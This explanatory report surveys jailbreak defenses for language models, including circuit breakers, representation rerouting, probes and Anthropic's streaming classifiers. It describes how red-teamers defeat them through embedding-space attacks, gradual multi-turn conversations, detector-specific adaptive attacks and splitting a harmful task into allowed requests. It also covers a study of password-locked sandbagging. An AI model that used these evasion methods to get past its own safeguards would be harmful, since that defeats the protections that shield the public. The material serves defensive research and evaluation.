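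The total loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change over the $T$ steps of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps. The weight on rerouting starts near 10 and falls to 5, while the weight on retention rises from almost 0 to 5. If the harmful activation has rotated by 45° and the harmless one has drifted by 0.2, the rerouting term contributes 6.7 to the total loss at step 15 and the retain term contributes 0.1. At the last step, the same activations contribute 3.5 and 1.0. Training therefore focuses on breaking up the harmful activations at first and gives more weight to repairing side effects later.

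The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. The procedure took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards, running the model takes the same amount of compute as before.

### Orthogonal or random

Rerouting grew out of RMU, an earlier method for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. RMU pushes harmful activations toward one fixed random vector, multiplied by a large constant. The loss is the distance that remains:

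$$\|h_s' - \alpha_{\mathrm{RMU}}\, r_{\mathrm{rand}}\|_2$$

The RMU loss pushes the model's internal representations of all harmful text toward the same arbitrary vector, but the developer has to find a constant that works. In the tests on Llama 3, training with this loss failed to converge. A version that drew a new random vector at each step did converge, but it let through 9.7% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

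On Mistral 7B, another small open model, RMU's random targets blocked more attacks than rerouting with the cosine loss, reducing attack success to 2.8% compared with 7.0%. But the RMU model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, while the rerouted model scored 7.5. The cosine loss blocked fewer attacks on one of the two models, so the case for it is that it trains reliably and does less damage to the model.

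### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested each model on harmful requests under nine kinds of attack, and once with no attack. The table gives the averages over all ten settings, along with two individual attacks and the capability scores:

| | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
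| Forced harmful opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

Circuit breakers nearly eliminated the model's vulnerability to attacks that force it to begin its response with harmful text. They were less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until it works.

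The researchers also tested a Mistral model whose safety training had targeted one specific attack. It resisted that attack slightly better than the circuit-breaker version did (7.8% against 11.2%), but its average across all the settings was much worse, at 31.7%.

Circuit breakers did better than probes in the study's comparison. Across five settings on Llama 3, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against circuit breakers, 6.8% against a small neural-network probe and 9.0% against a linear one. The probes had an easier test, because the attackers didn't know about them. But the probes were also simple and stopped an answer at a single suspicious token, without the averaging that Anthropic later used, so the result doesn't establish that changing activations works better than reading them.

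Working on activations doesn't necessarily beat training on outputs. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared preference training, which teaches a model to favor safe answers over harmful ones, with three ways of steering activations. With the same training data, a well-known role-play jailbreak succeeded 2.7% of the time after preference training and 30.8% with the best steering method. But the study didn't test circuit breakers, which change the weights instead of adjusting activations as the model runs.

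#### Images and agents

Zou and colleagues also added circuit breakers to a model that accepts images. An attacker can alter an image's pixels, often in ways people barely notice, until the model agrees to a harmful request. On 133 pairs of images and harmful prompts, the original model complied with 91.0% under this attack. A written instruction to avoid harm did not help (96.2%), but circuit breakers cut compliance to 14.3%. Scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within half a point of the original model's.

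To test agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful tool use. One was to email a named person about a fake $10 million lottery win. Llama 3 made the harmful tool call for 58% of these requests, and for 82% when the attacker forced its response to begin with the tool's name. With circuit breakers, these figures fell to 8% and 14%. The model's score on a standard test of harmless tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

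Each of those requests was harmful as a whole, so there was no legitimate part for the agent to finish, and the experiment measured whether the agent avoided the harmful call. The experiment also tested individual calls, so it provides little evidence about an agent that is interrupted halfway through a long job.

These are older results on small models, and the text experiments used single-turn conversations. But circuit breakers are still a common point of comparison, and *BarrierSteer* is one of the 2026 papers that test against them.

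### What the reader sees

When a circuit breaker fires, the text often turns into nonsense. In the phishing example, the two useful paragraphs would appear as normal. The third might start the fake bank message and then break down into word fragments or a single repeated syllable. The user would see no explanation unless the developer had added one.

The incoherence is so typical that Zou and colleagues used it to count false positives. For an ordinary model, they searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal. For the circuit-breaker models, they also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text very low probability. They noticed that the model's activations often became much larger after a circuit breaker fired, although training had targeted only their direction.

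Broken text makes it harder to measure whether an attack succeeded. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 by directly altering the numbers that represent the prompt. They made six attempts at each of 41 harmful tasks and kept the most harmful result. One widely used automatic judge counted 90% of the tasks as successful attacks, while another counted 29%. The researchers think the first judge relies too heavily on an answer's opening words and misses the nonsense that follows. A circuit breaker that fires a little late can therefore be rated a complete failure or a near success, depending on the judge.

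The training objective doesn't teach the model to return to the legitimate part of the task. The rerouting loss only pushes harmful activations away from their original direction, and it is zero once they are perpendicular to that direction. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the perpendicular space has 4,095 dimensions, and most points in it probably don't correspond to sensible text.

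The retain set doesn't fill this gap. It teaches the model to handle harmless conversations as before and, for Llama 3, to keep refusing harmful requests, but it has no examples of an answer that goes wrong and then returns to the useful part. Once the output has broken down, the model generates each new token from text that ends in gibberish, which makes recovery even less likely. Other researchers have trained models to discard what they have written and start again, but that requires a different kind of training example.

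A false positive is worse when the model produces incoherent text than when it refuses, because a user who receives a mistaken refusal can at least rephrase the question. Simko and colleagues warn that a model with circuit breakers may produce incoherent text when it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, and that this could itself cause harm in critical settings.

### Later versions of the loss

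Researchers soon tried to control where the harmful activations end up. RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, developed, has a loss with four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 - \alpha\|v_u\|_2 - \beta\,\mathrm{cos\_sim}(A_u) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, M')$$

The vector $v_s$ is the change in activations on safe text, and the first term keeps it small. The vector $v_u$ is the change on unsafe text, and the minus sign means that training pushes it to be large. The third term pushes all the new activations on unsafe prompts, $A_u$, to be similar to one another. Because some training examples pair unsafe prompts with refusals, this draws the activations toward a common, refusal-like direction. The last term keeps the new model's token probabilities on safe prompts close to the original model's.

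RepBend measures how far the model's representation of unsafe text moves, so a change from (1, 0) to (2, 0) counts as progress even though the direction is the same. Distance also has no upper limit, so, as Simko and colleagues point out, this part of the loss can keep falling indefinitely unless the developer stops training at the right moment.

Across eight kinds of attack on Llama 3, Yousefpour and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 3.1% for RepBend, compared with 8.0% for the circuit-breaker model that Zou's team had released and 8.6% for one that Yousefpour's team trained on their own data. The RepBend model usually refused in ordinary sentences, and produced garbled text on only 3 of 320 harmful prompts. Garbling was more common on Mistral, which the researchers attribute to its weaker safety training. The Llama version also produced random tokens when they forced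 it to begin with a harmful opening. The refusal-like direction seems to help mainly when the model can refuse from the start.

The same study found that the released circuit-breaker model had a serious false positive problem. It answered only 52% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, while the original Llama 3 answered 92%. The circuit-breaker model that Yousefpour's team trained answered 89%, probably in large part because its training data included harmless prompts from the same source as the test. A developer who leaves some type of harmless request out of the retain set may not notice the problem until users complain.

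Simko and colleagues went further by treating the problem as contrastive learning, a type of training that brings similar items together and pushes different ones apart. They showed that the circuit-breaker loss is a simple case of this approach. It moves harmful activations away from their old positions, but doesn't group the new ones together or separate them from harmless ones. Their loss does both. The part for harmful text is:

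$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h_s', \bar{h}') - d(h_s', h_s) + m\big)$$

Here $d$ measures distance, $\bar{h}'$ is the average of the new harmful activations, and $m$ is a safety margin. The loss is zero when an activation is closer to that average than to its old position by at least $m$. With a margin of 1, an activation at distance 1 from the average and 3 from its old position has a loss of zero. If it is only 1.5 from its old position, the loss is 0.5. A similar term for harmless text keeps its activations close to their old positions and far from the harmful average.

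On 80 harmful tasks, a strong search-based attack succeeded 13.75% of the time against the released circuit-breaker model, 11.25% against RepBend and never against the contrastive version. Simko and colleagues also found that RepBend's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 75% to 49%, while Yousefpour's team had reported a drop of only 1.5 points on the same test. Both teams started from Llama 3 8B, so the difference may come from how they posed the questions or which trained version they used. Each team found its own method best, which is a reason to trust the direction of these comparisons more than their size.

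Another variant, *X-Boundary* (2025), also trains an explicit separation between harmful and harmless activations. On Llama 3, it defended against an attack spread over several turns as well as circuit breakers did, and its average false positive rate was 20% lower.

### Rerouting toward a refusal or a stop

Zou and colleagues suggested that future work could redirect harmful activations toward the direction associated with refusal, or toward the vector for the end-of-text token, which marks the end of an answer. Either would replace gibberish with something a user could understand. Researchers have since come close to the first idea, but the second appears to remain untested in its exact form.

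RepBend's third term is a partial attempt at the first. A more direct version comes from unlearning, where the aim is to remove specific knowledge. LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), moves activations to a region where the model states that it can't answer. As *TULIP* (2026) describes the calculation, LUNAR averages the activations for prompts that the model already declines, such as questions about invented people. It then subtracts the average for the material to be forgotten. The result is a vector $r$, and training moves each unwanted activation by a fixed multiple of it:

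$$h_s' \approx h_s + c\,r$$

If the unwanted activations average (1, 0) and the activations when the model declines average (0, 1), then $r$ is (−1, 1). With $c = 1$, training moves (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the model can already produce a sensible sentence. The cosine loss would also accept (0, 1), but it would accept (0, −1) too, which might not correspond to anything meaningful. However, LUNAR is designed to make a model decline questions on a chosen subject, and it doesn't test interrupting a harmful answer partway through.

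Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, come closest to doing that. They measured two directions in a model's activations, one associated with harmful content and one with refusal. Successful jailbreaks weakened one or both while the model was processing the prompt. Once the harmful answer was under way, the harmfulness signal returned, but too late to change its course. The researchers trained the model so that the two signals rise together on harmful text:

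$$\mathcal{L}_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\mathrm{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each $p$ is the cosine similarity between the activations and one of the two directions, and the loss is zero only when both similarities exceed the margin $m$. The method applies this loss to the prompt and the answer, and also trains the model to write an explicit refusal. It reduced average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 on two small models, without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

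HARC's loss for the answer uses the average activation over the answer's first 32 tokens. In the phishing example, the harm begins well after that, in the third paragraph. The coupling might still carry over to later text, but training doesn't directly require it. The resulting refusal is clearer than gibberish but still leaves the user without the rest of the handout.

*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) is the closest work to the end-of-text idea. It trains a model to produce a special token when its answer becomes harmful. The provider's software can detect the token and filter the answer before the user sees it. This only works while the provider controls the output, because someone running the model on their own computer can ignore the token and keep reading.

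### The capability is still there

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King present evidence that rerouting suppresses a capability without erasing it. They were studying how to reveal abilities that a model hides during tests. They first trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. Then they added representation rerouting for prompts without the password.

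Without rerouting, the researchers could defeat the lock. They found the direction in the activations that separated locked from unlocked answers, and setting each activation's position along it to the unlocked value recovered 99% of the lost accuracy. With rerouting, the same edit left the model slightly worse than before (−11%), and even additional training recovered at most 19%.

The model still had the knowledge. With the password, its accuracy stayed within four percentage points of its original level. When Le and colleagues removed the rerouting adapter, the ordinary lock returned, which they already knew how to open. They attribute the failed edits to the adapter acting again each time the model computes a token, so that a fixed correction at one layer gets undone further along.

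In another test, on a circuit-breaker model that other researchers had released, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when scored on a single answer token. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%. Single-token tests can therefore miss most of a circuit breaker's effect.

The evidence that the knowledge survived comes from models the researchers made to hide answers to grade-school science questions, not dangerous knowledge. If the finding also holds for dangerous knowledge, the protection depends on who controls the weights. A user of a hosted chatbot can't remove an adapter, but someone who has downloaded the model may be able to remove it or train the harmful behavior back in. Yousefpour and colleagues found that further training on unsafe data restored harmful behavior in a model protected with RepBend.

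## How these blocks hold up under attack

A blocking mechanism is robust if it keeps working when people deliberately try to get past it. One number rarely captures this. An attack success rate of 2% can mean that one harmful request in 50 always gets through, or that any harmful request gets through after about 50 tries, which would hardly slow down a patient attacker.

### What to measure

The easiest test is to run a fixed set of known jailbreaks and count how many succeed. Anthropic did this when it measured a 1.4% success rate against its probe. Anyone with the same set can repeat the test on another defense. But the attackers wrote those jailbreaks without knowing about the defense, so they couldn't adapt to it.

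An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. The attacker may have the defense's code, or may only see which attempts it blocks and adjust the next one. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two Claude models with four families of automated attack, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks revised over many rounds.

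A jailbreak that unlocks a whole subject is more dangerous than one that unlocks a single answer. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. To find universal jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues gave human testers eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. They counted any strategy that worked on more than five as a high-risk vulnerability.

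Testers also record how many hours or attempts they needed to break a defense. A defense that determined attackers eventually beat can still be useful if beating it takes weeks, because the developer has time to notice the attempts, close accounts and retrain the classifier. Hours are a rough measure, though, because they depend on the testers' skill and are often the testers' own estimates.

Finally, an attacker needs an answer that is good enough to use. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a list of criteria for each question and used other model calls to check the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

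Disguising a request often lowers the quality of the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under a harsher one. Guessing would score about 25% because the questions have four options, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the milder disguise and only about 15% under the harsher one. The model probably loses accuracy because it has to reassemble a scattered question and encode its answer while also working on the science.

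The loss grows when a task has several steps. If the model got each step of a five-step procedure right independently at the rates above, it would complete all five correctly 22% of the time without a disguise, 2.8% of the time under the milder attack and 0.4% under the harsher one. An attacker who can't tell which steps are wrong would gain little from these answers.

### Circuit breakers against stronger attacks

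The first major challenge to circuit breakers came a month after their publication. Zou and colleagues had already tested them against an attack in embedding space. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An ordinary user can only choose the tokens, but someone who has the model's weights can feed in any numbers, including ones that match no token, and adjust them until the model produces the harmful answer. Zou's team reported that this attack worked 15.7% of the time on Mistral 7B and 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 8B, both with circuit breakers.

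Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker with unlimited control over a model's input should succeed every time, so a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak. They changed the attack to use a different rule for adjusting the numbers, start from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, and sample 20 answers over the course of each run.

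| Attack in embedding space | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New adjustment rule and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 sampled answers | 100% | 100% |

The last change affects how success is counted as well as the attack itself, because one harmful answer out of 20 now counts as a success. If each answer had an independent 15.7% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 20 would be harmful about 97% of the time. This way of counting is reasonable because a real attacker can discard the failures and keep the answer that works. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of the automatic judge's decisions by hand and concluded that they probably did not inflate the measured success rate.

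The improved attack was equally successful against three models that had no circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't specific to this defense. The attack also requires submitting embeddings instead of text, which hosted chatbots don't allow. The result therefore matters mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. On those models, circuit breakers can't reliably stop someone with the technical skill to run such an attack.

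#### Conversations that approach the harm gradually

Multi-turn attacks are a more practical threat, because the attacker needs only a chat window. In an attack called Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and refers back to the model's answers, moving closer to the harmful request each time. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, automated this attack against the Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals and allowed the attacking model up to ten turns per attempt.

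The automatic scorer counted 54.2% of the attempts as successful, only slightly fewer than against the original Llama 3. In Zou's single-prompt tests, the average success rate was 3.8%. The 54.2% figure is approximate because the researchers found that the scorer's results didn't always match their definition of success. For their main analysis, they carried out five attacks by hand and checked that each had worked.

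They then looked for the cause in the model's activations. They trained a probe on the original training data for circuit breakers to distinguish harmful from harmless answers to single prompts, and it classified 99.9% of new examples correctly. They then gave the model the final, harmful answer from each of the five conversations, with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The answer's wording stayed the same, so any change in the activations had to come from the context.

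With only the last exchange included, the probe generally labeled many of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange sharply reduced that share in most cases, and it tended to keep falling as the researchers added more. By the end of a full conversation, the activations for the harmful answer were closer to those for harmless text. Replacing the conversation with a blunt request for the same content moved the activations back toward those for harmful text.

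This suggests that a circuit breaker fails to fire because the activations it learned to disrupt never appear. No single turn looks harmful, so the model's activations stay in the range it uses for ordinary conversation, even while it writes something it would refuse to write if asked directly. The original argument for circuit breakers assumed that harmful text would produce similar activations however the attacker asked for it, but that assumption didn't hold in these conversations.

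Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a possible explanation, and five conversations with one small model can't establish it as a general rule. In a further test, they put the whole conversation into a single user message and the probe's results were nearly identical, so the effect seems to depend on what the context contains, not on whether the model wrote it. Developers could try adding gradual conversations to the circuit-breaker training set, since the existing training doesn't seem to carry over to them.

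### A 0% success rate that didn't last

A defense can look perfect in its first evaluation because nobody has yet built an attack that defeats it. JBShield, a detector that reads a model's activations, is an example. It screens the prompt before the answer begins, but it uses the same kind of signal as probes that monitor the answer. It computes one score for how strongly the activations indicate toxic content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

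JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B for attacks based on GCG, a method that uses computer search to find a string of characters that makes the model comply, even after they modified the attack to weaken the toxic signal. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger version that suppresses the model's tendency to refuse while keeping the toxicity score low. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the most successful one.

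JBShield's detector made this easier because it requires both scores to be high, so an attacker only has to lower one of them. The new attack left the jailbreak score alone. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples didn't fix the problem. The attack also succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against JBShield's second component, which is meant to counteract jailbreaks.

Derya and Sunar proposed a replacement that looks for inconsistency across the model's layers. It measures how closely the activations align with the direction associated with refusal, at several layers and several tokens, to produce a list of 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual the whole list is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

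$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for the new prompt, $\mu$ is the average list for a group of normal prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose the list has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt with readings of (1, 1) has a distance of about 1, but (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5 because the two numbers usually rise and fall together, even though neither reading is unusual by itself. The adaptive attack on JBShield left this kind of mismatch between layers.

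An attacker who knows about the new detector must suppress the refusal signal to make the model comply, but must also keep that signal normal at every layer the detector checks to avoid being caught. When Derya and Sunar attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation.

That is much better than JBShield's 53.4%. It is also more believable than 0%, because it comes from an attack aimed at the new detector. But the detector's designers ran this test themselves, as JBShield's designers did when they got 0%. Derya and Sunar point to earlier attacks that produced harmful answers while keeping thousands of activations looking normal, and they don't claim that checking more numbers alone makes their detector safe.

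### People attacking Anthropic's classifiers

The best evidence on streaming classifiers comes from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. Cunningham and colleagues paid people through a bounty program to attack four versions of Anthropic's classifiers:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
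| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

All these rates are tiny, partly because most attempts are small variations on an idea that isn't working. Testers also found few vulnerabilities, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which all judge the answer in the context of the prompt. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate.

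The comparison has other weaknesses. The older pair of classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the later systems guarded other Claude models. For the cascade, Anthropic also changed the questions and how it paid testers. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model makes little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

The time needed to find a break doesn't follow the same order. Four of the 13 strategies used against the oldest system got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, and these took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own account. One strategy did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the final system took 30. A week of work is therefore sometimes enough for a bounty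 hunter to find a serious weakness, even in the best of these systems.

Nobody in the program found a strategy that got all eight questions answered in enough detail against the cascade or the final system, which testers attacked for about 1,700 hours in total. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty program only tests what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, so it can't rule out a break by a better-equipped team.

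### Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 extended this kind of system to cybersecurity, including long tasks in which the model acts through tools. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

#### Tests before the release

Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a bug bounty with a public and a private part. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, that the bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, roughly that many hours came from the public part, where participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks,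 each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. The private part, on Fable 5 itself, received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

Participants couldn't connect their own automated attack software to the model or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, restrictions that real attackers might not face. Anthropic's internal attacker, an AI agent built on a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful, could rewind and try again for up to 400 turns. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards.

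Two outside teams tested the launch version of the safeguards and got very different results. One unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed their own attacks and within a few hours had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to tasks in which the model sometimes took several harmful steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get the model to finish a long task.

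The institute called its findings interim and warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models. Still, the contrast with the partner's 0% is what one would expect if the defense had been developed with the known jailbreaks in mind. The protection also held up better on long tasks than on single questions, as Anthropic intended. It had weighted the training data toward long tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

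Another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8, running nearly the same safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The team had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. It spent about five more days on a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking without finding a universal jailbreak.

#### The disputed jailbreak

Shortly after Fable 5's release on June 9, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents to prompt the model, and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems, because some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already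 public.

The disagreement is partly about the difference between a refusal and a block. People have long been able to persuade nearly all language models to continue after refusing, but the classifiers run separately and can still block the answer. Pliny's screenshots could therefore be genuine without showing that anyone had beaten the classifiers. However, Anthropic itself judged the answers harmless and conducted the review of recent usage that found no successful bypass.

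#### The government's order

The US government's June 12 order had a different cause, the Amazon researchers' report described earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

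Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI developers. It suspects that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It says it aims to keep the unavoidable jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. For this monitoring, it requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days.

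Anthropic argues, based on its own tests, that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all did so. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. These results are good evidence that the reported outputs added little to what attackers already had, but weaker evidence about the technique, which someone might have been able to develop further.

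According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards with and without the new classifier and considered them extremely strong. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after almost three weeks. The government had meanwhile become more willing to step in. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* covers both Fable 5's return and a government decision to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

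### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. After redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes:

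| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
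| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it confidential | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the jailbreak in that report would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale.

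Anthropic illustrates how capability gain affects a jailbreak's severity with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects it.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to measure how much danger it adds. But the baseline rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model with weak safeguards. A jailbreak's rating could then fall from high to low even though its output is as dangerous as before, and the scale would not reflect the overall increase in risk. The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in how regulators respond to jailbreaks of their products, so governments have good reason to examine the scoring rules closely before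 relying on them.

### The September 2026 tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5. A jailbreak is critical only if it is easy to find, easy to use and broad, and the model adds a lot to an attacker's abilities, so many less severe jailbreaks could still exist. In a revised version of Anthropic's internal test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

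Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on a wide range of strategies, including some from real attacks. The attacker sought answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In a test on 24 pieces of code with known flaws, it could get Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities, which Anthropic now permits, but it never obtained a working exploit.

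The UK AI Security Institute, which had broken Fable 5's protection on single questions within hours, did not take part in this round of testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute do pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. The results for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards therefore come from Anthropic and the testers it hired or worked with.

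Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers divided a harmful task into requests that each looked educational or defensive, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. The safeguards blocked the testers whenever they stated the real goal.

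Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps that turned Fable 5.1's harmless-looking material into an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, in which case these sessions added little danger. But the testers also got around the classifiers without having to make them misclassify anything, because Anthropic's policy allows each request and Fable 5.1 was never shown what the pieces were for.

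## The argument that no filter can catch everything

In the September tests, Trajectory Labs got past Fable 5.1's safeguards by splitting a harmful task into requests that the rules allow. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already described this method and argued that no filter on a model's text can fully prevent it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a similar limit. For some models, an attacker can defeat any filter that uses much less computation than the model it guards.

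To illustrate both arguments, suppose a jar at a school fair holds 544 sweets, and whoever guesses the number wins them. The fair's chatbot knows the number, and a filter blocks any answer that reveals it.

### Encoded answers

Glukhov and colleagues start from three premises. First, if a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version that the reader can decode. Second, the model can follow instructions to encode its answer. Third, the filter receives only the answer and has no information about which codes the reader knows.

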